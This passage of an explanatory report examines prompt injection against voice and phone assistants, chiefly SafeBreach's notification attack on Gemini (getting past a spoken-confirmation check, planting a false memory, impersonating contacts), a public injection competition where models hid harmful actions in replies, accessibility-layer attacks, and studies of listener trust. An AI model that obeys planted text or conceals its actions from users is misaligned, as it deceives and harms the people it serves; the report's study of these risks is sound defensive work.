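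Because of those rules, Gemini refused every time Yair tried to make it open a window with the method from the calendar study. A spoken "yes" usually protects the user, but Yair eventually found a way to make the user and Gemini's safety check interpret the same exchange differently, so that the user's answer approved an action the user didn't know about.

With that obstacle gone, Gemini again controlled windows, lights and a boiler, and opened web addresses that could reveal the phone's approximate location. It also joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video from the phone, although Yair had manually changed a network setting on the test phone for this demonstration.

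Gemini also did two things that the calendar attack had not achieved. It stored a false fact in its long-term memory, that the user's name was Danny, and it set up a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. SafeBreach warns that a false entry planted through a phone could also affect Gemini on a tablet, computer or smart speaker, because the memory belongs to the user's account. A wrong name is harmless and easy to notice. Yair did not test whether Gemini would store a more serious error, such as a wrong bank, doctor or emergency contact.

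SafeBreach reported the findings to Google on August 17, 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement about the calendar attacks. That short interval is some evidence against Nassi and colleagues' assumption that an attacker would need months of expert work. The comparison is imperfect, since Google had not adopted exactly the safeguards they proposed, and Yair already knew the product well. Still, he worked from outside Google, by trial and error, and had to guess how the safety check worked from Gemini's responses.

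Google treated the report as a high priority. On November 14, 2025, 89 days after receiving it, the company confirmed that it had stopped the attacks by improving its content classifier, a filter meant to catch planted instructions before the assistant acts on them. Google made the change on its own servers, so users did not need to update anything. The Hacker News reports that SafeBreach lists no CVE number for the flaw, which security teams usually use to look up known vulnerabilities. Users can avoid the risk altogether by disconnecting Utilities in Gemini's settings or withdrawing the Google app's permission to read notifications, but they then lose the feature.

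The published attacks should therefore no longer work, though SafeBreach relies on Google's confirmation and reports no retest of its own. Differently worded attacks might still succeed. After the calendar study, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) that prompt injection is a fundamental property of current models, and that nobody can block such attacks as a class without new basic science. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

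Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that it is building further safeguards into Android for when Gemini acts on a user's behalf. These may well make it harder for an attacker to make Gemini open a window or start a video call, but it is less clear that they would catch a fake message from a manager that asks the user to act instead.

### From a working attack to a number of victims

One successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible on the version tested. Yair's recordings show that Gemini could attribute a false message to a real contact, but not how often it would have done so on other people's phones, with different apps, languages and numbers of waiting notifications. He reports that the older method failed in all his attempts, but gives no corresponding figure for the new one.

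The researchers also did not test whether listeners would act on the false message. SafeBreach states that a victim who hears it from a trusted assistant is "highly likely to comply without second-guessing it", but the company offers no experiment to support this. The claim is plausible for a small request from a manager and less so for a large payment.

The missing numbers matter more than they may seem to, because they multiply. The expected number of victims is the product of the number of messages sent, the share of recipients who ask Gemini to read their notifications while the message is waiting, the share of those cases where the attack works, and the share of listeners who then do as they are told. Using invented percentages, a million messages would produce 500 victims if 1% of recipients ask, the attack works half the time and 10% of listeners comply. If 0.1% ask, the attack works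 one time in twenty and 1% comply, there would be one victim for every two million messages. No published figure for this attack rules out either case. Other researchers have at least measured, in the laboratory, how often a range of models follow planted text.

An attacker who targets one person can send several messages, choose a request that fits that person's habits and wait. For a finance director or a journalist, the mere possibility of a successful attack may be reason enough to turn the feature off.

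SafeBreach also has a commercial reason to stress the worst outcomes. Its post refers customers to their account representative, invites everyone else to book a discussion with one of its experts, and describes false messages from contacts as "social engineering on steroids". This is a weaker reason to doubt the basic finding, since Google had a strong incentive to dispute a false report and instead changed its product. Google, for its part, has a reason to describe attacks as theoretical even when they were demonstrated on video. The academics also wanted their work to have an impact. Nassi and colleagues wrote that they hoped it would be a "wake-up call" for the industry.

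The press coverage adds little independent evidence. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* calls the flaw critical, although SafeBreach's post contains no severity rating. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, adds Yair's comment to the news site Dark Reading that all outside input should be treated as untrusted. Both articles otherwise draw on SafeBreach's account, and neither reports that anyone else reproduced the attack.

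The evidence is also narrow because the three demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 all concern Gemini, and Yair took part in two of them. They do not show that Gemini is less secure than Siri, Alexa+ or Meta's glasses. Researchers may have looked harder at Gemini because it reaches so many phones and Google rewards people for reporting flaws. Nassi and colleagues warned that Apple's assistant might be attacked next, though they did not test this. They noted that Apple's software summarizes incoming notifications automatically, so planted text could reach the model before the user asks for anything.

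The researchers also expected untargeted attacks. An attacker could plant text in a restaurant's Google Maps listing and wait for any user to ask Gemini where to eat. A driver would be likely to ask that question aloud.

### The record of real-world use

The Hacker News reported that there is no evidence that anyone used the notification attack outside SafeBreach's tests. Google said the same about the false alert in email summaries. Neither explained how anyone had searched for such attacks, and successful ones would be hard to find. A victim of contact impersonation would remember a message from their manager. If the documents later leaked, the victim would probably suspect the manager's account first, and the stranger's notification that caused the leak might no longer be on the phone.

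Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for known patterns of planted instructions, then used Gemini and human reviewers to filter out false alarms. SecurityWeek reports that they found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to improve a site's search ranking and helpful guidance for AI systems, along with some malicious attacks.

Google, as quoted by Slashdot, says most of the authors were individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and that they had not copied the advanced methods in recent research. A few pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A percentage increase can look dramatic when the starting number is small, and some of this growth may reflect greater interest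 in the subject rather than more capable criminals.

The security company Forcepoint did a similar search and was somewhat more worried. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organized tools rather than isolated experiments.

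These searches show that people outside research laboratories plant instructions for AI systems, some with bad intentions. They reveal much less about voice assistants, because a page can contain planted text for months without any assistant reading it, and the archive does not record what happened when one did. The archive also contains only public pages, whereas the attacks on Gemini arrived through private emails, calendar invitations and phone notifications. The companies that deliver those messages could count such attempts better than anyone searching the open web.

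## How often models obey planted text or misreport a source

The demonstrations on Gemini did not show how often planted text works. Laboratory tests have since measured this rate for other models and tasks. To count failures, a tester first has to decide what the model should have done with the text.

### Whose instructions count

An assistant needs a ranking of whose instructions take priority among the sender, the user and the assistant's maker only when a message tries to direct it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published such a ranking for their models.

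Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude acts for its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions inside them "as information rather than as commands that must be heeded". Anthropic's example is an email that tells its reader to do something, which a user passes on to Claude. Claude should not simply obey the email, but the fact that it makes such a demand should inform how Claude helps the user.

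The rule also applies to assistants built from several models. If one copy of Claude reads the inbox and passes a summary to a second copy that manages the task, the second should treat the summary as information too. Anthropic also wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, so planted text should not gain authority by making that claim.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026, and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules at the top, then developers, then users. Text from anywhere else has no authority by default. According to an extract in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, OpenAI wanted models to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to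 treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" in the new version, but manipulation by third parties has become more prominent. It is now one of three main sources of risk, whereas in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), malicious instructions hidden in a website were one example of how a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

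The two companies therefore agree that the assistant speaks for its user, within limits set by the developer and the maker, and that a text's author cannot change this by asking. This rule can be hard to apply. Suppose Marta writes to the football group, "Ignore my earlier message, kick-off is at five." This is an instruction inside untrusted text, but the assistant should follow it by leaving the earlier time out of its summary. If a stranger who had joined the group wrote the same sentence, the assistant should not drop Marta's message. To tell the two cases apart, the model has to track who wrote each message, using only the labels in a long sequence of tokens.

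An assistant that treats instructions in a source as information must still decide whether to mention them to the listener. If an email asks it to announce a stolen password, the assistant could report the request, or leave it out and summarize the rest. Both options treat the instruction as information. Reporting the request alerts the user to a suspicious sender, but only if the user catches the words "this email asks me to".

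Speech also makes the rule harder to apply because OpenAI's 2024 wording identifies untrusted text partly by quotation marks and data formats. When someone reads a letter aloud to a voice assistant, those markers are missing, and the letter's words may appear in the transcript as the user's own.

These documents describe how developers intend models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

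### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition to make AI models obey planted text. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes, and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

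The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. The model used tools for tasks such as shopping, banking or controlling a home in 18 of them, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer by looking at screenshots in 8. Each began with a conversation in which a user had asked for something ordinary. The contestant wrote one part of the outside material, such as the body of an email or a product review, to try to make the model take a specified action the user would not want.

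In one scenario close to what voice assistants do, a user asks whether there are any urgent emails. The inbox has an email about a critical contract deadline and another that looks like marketing but contains the planted text. If the attack succeeds, the model leaves the deadline email out of its summary and marks it as read, so the user won't find it among the unread messages later.

Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, and against Opus in 13. Attacks on models using tools, the group that includes the email scenario, succeeded more often (4.8%) than attacks on models operating a computer (3.1%) or writing software (2.5%).

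Even a 0.5% success rate leaves a risk, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need 139 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once against Opus, and 8 against Gemini. Real attempts are not independent, because contestants learned from their failures and some scenarios were much harder than others. But the number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and the researchers saw no sign that contestants were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

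Unlike a stranger sending an email, contestants saw the whole preceding conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for and could read the model's answer before trying again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The organizers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen for planted text, including the kind Google used to stop SafeBreach's attacks. The results are for the models alone, so a product built on one of them may do considerably better.

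The ranking also warrants some caution. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but not of Google, whose model came last. However, contestants saw the models only under random names, and most models attracted a similar number of attackers.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, so Google's models had improved a good deal between versions. All of these models now have successors, and the exact rates matter less than two patterns in the results.

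Some attacks carry over from one model to another. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models in 44 to 81% of cases, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to know which model a pair of glasses uses.

More capable models are not reliably better at resisting attacks. Across the models, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to how often attacks succeeded, and chance could explain the relationship. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same science score, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

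### What the final answer gave away

In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user revealed neither the action nor the planted text. A second language model judged the reply. In the other seven scenarios, a program checked only whether the model had taken the action. The headline success rate therefore mostly measures concealed attacks.

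For some models, the paper's figures are enough to separate how often the model took the harmful action from how often its reply then concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. For the Claude models, dividing the overall rate by the share of harmful actions concealed gives a rough estimate of how often they took the action.

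| Model | Concealed success, share of all attempts | Share of harmful actions that also passed the reply test | Harmful action, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3% (estimated) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 3% (estimated) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2% (estimated) |

By the competition's measure, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against Haiku as against Opus. Much of that difference arises because, when Opus took the harmful action, its reply more often contained some hint of it. Opus took the harmful action perhaps two thirds as often as Haiku.

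How much this helps depends on the user. Someone at a computer can reread the answer, notice an odd sentence and open the record of what the software did. Dziemian and colleagues point out that such records are too long and complex for most people to inspect, and so treat the final answer as what the user sees of events in practice. A driver or someone wearing glasses without a display may have only the spoken answer, so if it doesn't mention a deadline, nothing else prompts them to look for one.

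A listener might miss a clue that would have caused a reply to fail the test. The judging model had a written transcript and a list of what to look for, while a driver hears the sentence once, in traffic, without a list. Nobody tested the competition's replies on listeners, so the rate of harm that such listeners fail to notice could lie anywhere between the first and last columns of the table. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that range is from one attempt in twelve to one in six.

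### Phone agents and the accessibility layer

Some assistants operate a phone's apps for the user. They often read the screen through Android's accessibility layer, a structured description of buttons, labels and text that screen readers also use. An app can put words in this description that sighted users never see.

In *Not an A11y* (August 2026), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues tested two programs of this kind, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two freely downloadable language models. Across 420 trials, they placed instructions in a notification, a calendar entry, a shopping list, a contact's notes and several other places, including a label that only the accessibility layer exposed. The user's requests were routine, such as a summary of the day's events. The planted instructions were usually to open the phone's settings and fetch a harmless technical detail.

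With Google's Gemma 4 model, MobileRun followed the planted text to the end 82% of the time overall, and Mobile-Use did so 75% of the time. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, the rates were 54% and 15%. Mobile-Use splits its work among several specialized components, but this made little difference with Gemma. The choice of model mattered more, as it had in the competition.

The two studies counted different things, which makes it hard to compare these rates with the competition's much lower ones. Deivasigamani and colleagues repeated a small set of prepared attacks five times each, whereas the competition counted every failed attempt by its contestants. The phone study also didn't require attacks to be hidden from the user. An attack succeeded only if the requested detail appeared in the program's answer or its records, so a user might have noticed something strange.

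The study's definition of a harmless outcome is also too lenient for voice assistants. The researchers did not count it as a failure if a program quoted or summarized the planted text without acting on it. That is reasonable for software that taps buttons, but a spoken summary that repeats an instruction to "confirm the new account today" without saying who wrote it could mislead the listener.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

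Models also misreport texts that nobody has tampered with. The best-known case involved the AI summaries of iPhone notifications that Apple introduced in autumn 2024. When several notifications from one app were waiting, the phone condensed them into a line or two.

In December 2024, an iPhone combined three BBC News notifications into one summary. The summary was accurate about Syria and South Korea but falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, and it complained to Apple. The previous month, a similar summary of *New York Times* notifications stated that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

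Summaries of notifications from the BBC's sports app contained more errors in January 2025. One named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final, which he then won. Another described the tennis player Rafael Nadal as a Brazilian who had come out as gay. The story was about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player.

Each summary attributed to a news organization something it had not reported. The false sentence about Mangione was an insertion, in the sense used for the supplier's invoice, and the BBC's icon also made it a misattribution. No attacker was involved, but the reader had the same reason to believe the statement as the accountant had to believe "Ines says". The two accurate items beside it probably made the false one more credible.

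Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. On January 16, 2025, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, which it released to the public later that month. It also italicized summaries of other apps' notifications. With iOS 26, in September 2025, Apple brought news summaries back for users who switch them on, with a warning that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline.

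Readers can tell from the italics that a model wrote the words, but only if they know what the italics mean. There seems to be no spoken equivalent. The tone Siri plays before reading a notification only signals that speech is coming, and a warning in the settings menu appears long before someone hears a particular headline. An assistant that read "BBC News" and then a faulty summary would sound just like one reading the BBC's own words.

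Apple never published an error rate, and the public examples came from people who noticed a mistake and shared a picture of it. Such reports catch startling errors about famous people but would miss a summary that changed the time of a dentist's appointment. They are also limited to errors that appear on a screen.

### Sourcing in answers about the news

In February 2025, the BBC published a more systematic study of such errors. Its journalists assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news, and found significant problems in 51% of them. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% had altered wording or did not appear in the article.

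The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages. They judged that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing: 31% of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Some answers still named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

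Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the others. It also came last in the injection competition, but the two results don't show a shared weakness. A model can credit an article to the wrong newspaper without being prone to follow planted instructions, and the audit tested whole products with web search, while the competition tested models with their filters off.

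The sourcing figure also doesn't apply directly to spoken answers. Journalists could mark an answer down because it had no link, or because the link led to a page that did not support the claim. A spoken answer has no links. It may name a broadcaster or no source at all, and either way the listener has no page to open. An assistant could therefore make fewer sourcing errors when speaking because it gives fewer sources.

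Both studies concern questions about the news, where a model has to search, choose among articles and keep up with events that change by the hour. This is harder than summarizing three messages from a football team. The broadcasters also have an interest in the subject, since assistants use their reporting and may draw away their audiences. But they published their criteria and many of the faulty answers, and mistakes such as naming the wrong pope are clearly factual.

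### Gaps that go unmentioned

Omissions are harder to count than false statements, because a tester has to know what a complete answer would have contained. They are also harder for users to notice. A user may catch a false headline if it contradicts something they know, but if a voice assistant fails to open one of three unread emails and fluently summarizes the other two, the user will assume that the summary covers everything.

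Anthropic wants its models to disclose such gaps. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that a model that declines all or part of a task should be open about not helping, though it may keep its reasons to itself. By that standard, an assistant that drops a suspicious passage from a summary should tell the user it left something out. This matters for security as well as honesty. In the competition's email scenario, the attacker wanted an omission, and a user who is used to being told about gaps has a better chance of questioning an answer that mentions none.

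### Typed tests and spoken answers

None of these tests had a model speak to a listener. The competition used text and screenshots, and the phone study used text from the accessibility layer and added screenshots in some trials. Apple's errors appeared on screens, and the broadcasters assessed written answers.

Results from written tests should carry over fairly well to assistants that write an answer and then convert it to speech, since the model's mistake is already in the text. However, the maker may instruct the model to keep spoken answers brief, which leaves less room to name a source or include the stray sentence that would have revealed an attack. Written tests are weaker evidence about models that produce speech directly, because makers train these models differently.

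The need for fast replies may also make voice assistants slightly more vulnerable. Many models can reason at length before answering, but a driver will not wait half a minute for a summary of two messages. Most models in the competition had this reasoning switched off, which resembles the conditions of a quick spoken reply. The researchers could compare both settings for only one model, Kimi K2. The collected attacks worked on it 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without, a small difference.

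## Experiments on hearing versus reading

A model's mistake does harm only if the person who hears it believes it. SafeBreach assumed, without testing, that most people would. In related psychology experiments, some people read a text, others hear the same words, and both groups judge what they have learned. Listeners are usually slightly more trusting, though in some experiments readers were.

### Search answers on a screen and from a speaker

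Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (2024), ran two online experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany, most of them young adults. They told participants they were trying out either a new search engine or a new smart speaker, both named Yoursearch. One group read six answers laid out like search results. The other heard recordings of the same answers in Alexa's voice. After each answer, participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate it seemed, from 1 to 7.

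Three of the six answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. Some answers cited an official authority or a public broadcaster, others cited a lifestyle magazine, a commercial site or a question-and-answer site, and others cited no source.

Listeners gave higher average ratings than readers in both experiments, 5.66 against 5.44 in the first and 5.75 against 5.54 in the second. The effect sizes were d = 0.26 and 0.25, where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. A randomly chosen listener would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if hearing made no difference.

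| Average credibility, 1 to 7 | Read, first experiment | Heard, first experiment | Read, second experiment | Heard, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Answers with false information | 5.16 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| Answers from a reputable source | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| Answers without a source | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |

Most of the difference came from the false answers. False information lowered readers' ratings by about 0.6 points in both experiments, but listeners' ratings by only 0.31 and 0.38. Readers did not do well either, still rating the false answers above 5 out of 7.

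The results for sources are less consistent. In the first experiment, readers marked down an answer without a source nearly as much as one from a doubtful source, while listeners trusted it as much as one from a reputable source. Listeners did not seem to miss an absent source, but they did take a named one into account, lowering their ratings to 5.40 when the voice named a doubtful source.

In the second experiment, readers no longer penalized missing sources, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they reacted to sources in the overall test (p = .17). However, Gaiser and Utz's table of estimates for this experiment shows a significant difference for answers without a source (p = .006), which is hard to reconcile with the overall test. In both experiments, listeners found an unsourced answer at least as credible as one from a reputable source.

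In the first experiment, listeners also rated the smart speaker as a whole more credible than readers rated the search engine, but in the second this difference fell just short of significance (p = .06). Results from the first experiment also suggested that the groups differed most over missing sources when the topic did not interest them much, but there was no sign of this in the second.

The participants had little to do but listen, unlike someone who asks a smart speaker a question while cooking. Gaiser and Utz suspect that people are even less critical in everyday use. But the participants had not asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose by believing a wrong answer, so someone who hears that their own meeting has moved may pay closer attention than they did.

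Gaiser continued this work in a doctoral thesis defended in March 2026. The thesis found that people appreciate the convenience of smart speakers but rarely question their answers, according to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an announcement by IWM, the research institute in Tübingen where Gaiser did the work. Gaiser proposes interactive functions for verifying answers, but warns that they help only people who use them. A driver who already believes the summary about the supplier's invoice would have no reason to use them.

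### The voice and the conversation

Unlike a search page, a smart speaker also replies much as a person would. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of hearing from the effect of conversation. In two experiments with 1,222 people, some participants read a text as a Wikipedia page, some watched a recording of ChatGPT typing out the same text, and some watched a video of Alexa speaking it.

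Half of the answers were accurate, and the other half contained factual errors or internal contradictions. People could notice the contradictions without knowing the subject. In one answer, the advice to make loud noises near a wolf was correct, but the reason given was that the wolf would then not notice you. Utz describes a similar answer about appendicitis, in which a list of the most common symptoms was followed by the claim that about 80% of patients do not have them.

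In both experiments, people who heard Alexa were worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones than people who read the encyclopedia page. In the first experiment, people who read the chatbot's answers did better than the Alexa listeners and about as well as the encyclopedia readers. In the second, they did worse than the encyclopedia readers and no better than the Alexa listeners. Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference.

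Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversational style each make errors harder to notice. That conclusion is reasonable, but because the chatbot's position shifts, it is unclear how much each contributes. Displaying a voice assistant's answer in a chat window may therefore remove only part of the problem.

Participants said that they trusted online encyclopedias most, but they rated the answers from Alexa and ChatGPT as more credible. Surveys that ask people whether they trust their voice assistant may therefore be a poor measure of whether they believe a particular answer.

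The experiments also give some reason to doubt that speech is convincing because it is harder to process. Listeners found the answers harder to understand than readers did. But participants who found the answers easy to understand also tended to find them more credible, so on its own this difficulty should have made listeners more sceptical. The two groups did not differ in how much mental effort they reported.

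Another possibility is that people give a conversational partner the benefit of the doubt. Participants felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when they heard Alexa or watched ChatGPT type, and those with a stronger feeling of this also gave higher credibility ratings. Anderl and colleagues measured these impressions but did not vary them independently, so they cannot tell whether the impressions caused the higher ratings.

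In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) compared the persuasiveness of a typed assistant and a spoken one. Even when the spoken version also displayed the conversation as text, people perceived the typed assistant as more human-like, which improved their attitude to the brand. Speech took more mental effort, which made people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Neither effect made the spoken assistant more persuasive. Like Anderl and colleagues, they found that an assistant does not need a voice to seem human, but they found a larger role for mental effort.

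### New technologies sound safer than they read

*Language modality influences risk perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on opinions, unlike the experiments on search answers, which used questions with right and wrong answers. Across the three experiments, 984 people either read short descriptions of technologies or heard a person read them in a neutral tone. Each description listed the advantages and disadvantages of a technology that most participants did not know well, such as vaccine strips or a power mat. Participants then rated each technology's risk and benefit from 1 to 9.

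In all three experiments, listeners rated benefits further above risks than readers did. The gap was 2.37 points for listeners and 1.62 for readers in the first experiment, 2.03 and 1.50 in the second, and 1.28 and 0.30 in the third. These effects are again small, with partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor accounts for, between .01 and .03. In the first experiment, the gap differed significantly between listeners and readers, but the risk and benefit ratings did not differ significantly on their own.

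The third experiment added nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food. For these, the averages for listeners and readers differed by no more than 0.03 points. Geipel and colleagues attribute this to people's feelings about the technologies. Most people already had settled feelings about nuclear power, whereas listeners felt more positive than readers about the new technologies, which partly accounted for their more favourable judgments.

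Why spoken descriptions produce warmer feelings is less clear. Listeners enjoyed the task less than readers did and felt no more familiar with the technologies, which is evidence against the explanation that speech is easier to process. Geipel and colleagues also doubt that the extra effort of remembering speech explains the result, because in earlier research, giving readers of the same descriptions an additional mental task did not change their feelings about the technologies.

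Inattention fits the results somewhat better. Listeners felt less involved in the task than readers, and this partly accounted for the difference in their judgments. Other research suggests that people take in good news more quickly and easily than bad, so someone who is half listening may give less weight to the disadvantages. But Geipel and colleagues found no consistent difference between listeners and readers in how well they recognized the risks and benefits they had learned about.

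This matters for summaries that include a warning. Suppose the assistant had accurately told the driver that Ines approved the invoice but wanted to speak to them before they paid it. The driver might remember every word and still attach too little importance to the condition. However, this extrapolates from vaccine strips to invoices, and the null result for familiar technologies is a reason for caution, since paying a supplier is routine for someone who manages a company's accounts.

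These results also do not show that the listeners were wrong, because the readers may have been too pessimistic. The descriptions were balanced, and nobody knows how far apart the risk and benefit ratings of a power mat should be on a scale from 1 to 9.

### Gaps that the assistant announces

In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) found that conversation can make people more critical. They asked American online workers to imagine choosing a restaurant for dinner with friends. The restaurant's hygiene grade was sometimes missing. In the first experiment, with 1,811 people, some saw a Yelp listing and others heard a recorded phone call in which the restaurant declined to give its grade. The second experiment, with 905 people, replaced the phone call with Google Assistant, which told the customer that the owner had decided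 not to report the grade.

People who heard that the grade was missing were less willing to eat at the restaurant than people who saw the same gap on Yelp. They were also more likely to remember later that it was missing, and to mention hygiene when they explained their choice. A typed conversation with Google Assistant had a similar but weaker effect. A third experiment found a similar effect when people considered a dog walker whose customer references were unavailable.

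This seems to contradict Gaiser and Utz, whose listeners did not mind that an answer lacked a source. The difference is that Google Assistant told people that information was missing, while the Yoursearch speaker left out the source without saying so. A spoken sentence about missing information is harder to overlook than a dash or a short label on a crowded Yelp page.

This is encouraging for an assistant that drops a suspicious passage from an email. If it says that it left something out, the listener may take the warning more seriously than a reader would take a small notice on a screen. But in the first experiment, people who heard the phone call and also saw the Yelp listing were less sceptical than people who only heard the call. Gurney and colleagues had expected the two groups to be equally sceptical.

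People can also be suspicious of a device without doubting what it tells them. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo presented a recommendation to 180 people through a smart speaker, a voice on a phone, or text on a phone. The smart-speaker group was the most concerned about security. Such concern may be about microphones and personal data, and would not necessarily lead people to check what the device says about an invoice, for example.

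Listeners were less critical when they had to find a fault themselves and more critical when the assistant pointed out a gap, so the task probably explains more of the disagreement between these studies than the sound of the voice does. Familiarity with the topic also mattered in the experiments on technologies.

The influence of the voice is harder to judge. Gaiser and Utz used Alexa's voice. Geipel and colleagues used three young Americans with a standard accent, because an unfamiliar accent can reduce trust, and their results did not depend on which of the three was speaking. But neither team compared several synthetic voices, and current assistants sound much more natural than Alexa did in Gaiser and Utz's recordings.

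### Covertly reworded news from an Alexa device

*Meet Malexa, Alexa's Malicious Twin* (Sharevski, Babin and colleagues, 2020) describes something closer to an attack, a news app for Alexa that replaced words in genuine headlines before the device read them aloud. The paper calls an Alexa device running this app "Malexa". An attacker who did this would not have to invent a story or imitate a news organization, because the listener already trusts the source.

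The researchers invited 220 people to a laboratory in Chicago and told them that they were testing a news app about workplace safety. Each person asked the device for the news and heard three headlines about companies that had broken safety rules. Half of them heard the original headlines, and the other half heard versions that made the government's response sound more lenient. Everyone then answered three questions on a seven-point scale and afterwards learned the true purpose of the study.

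| What participants judged | Average, original headlines | Average, reworded headlines | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|
| How adequate the government's response was | 4.76 | 2.50 | .512 |
| Whether the workers benefited from it | 4.83 | 3.50 | .335 |
| Whether the companies benefited from it | 2.94 | 4.17 | .305 |

The effect size r ranges from 0 (no difference between the groups) to about 1, and by convention .3 is a medium effect and .5 a large one. Sharevski and colleagues interpret the results to mean that people who heard the reworded headlines thought the government had responded less adequately, helped the workers less and favoured the companies more.

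The result would be the opposite on the scale printed in the paper, which runs from 1 ("extremely adequate" or "strongly agree") to 7 ("extremely inadequate" or "strongly disagree"). An average of 2.50 would then mean that the people who heard of lenient treatment found the government's response more adequate. They would also have agreed more that the workers benefited, and less that the companies did.

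The most likely explanation is that the paper prints the scale the wrong way round, because the researchers' interpretation fits both the headlines and the percentages they report. More than 80% of the women who heard the original headlines called the response adequate, compared with 25.6% of those who heard the reworded ones. But if the researchers confused the direction of the scale when they analysed the answers, these percentages would contain the same mistake. The size of the effects does not depend on the scale's direction.

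A more serious limitation is that all participants listened to the headlines. Without a group that read them, the experiment cannot show that speech made the rewording more effective or harder to notice.

The rewording was also less subtle than the researchers' description suggests. They aimed to change how people perceived the facts without changing the facts. One reworded headline kept the $130,000 penalty, but the company went from facing "major retribution" to escaping lightly. In another, a fine became a token punishment. Someone who hears that a company got off lightly and concludes that the government was lenient has understood the sentence correctly. The original wording was also slanted, towards harshness, so the experiment has no neutral version for comparison.

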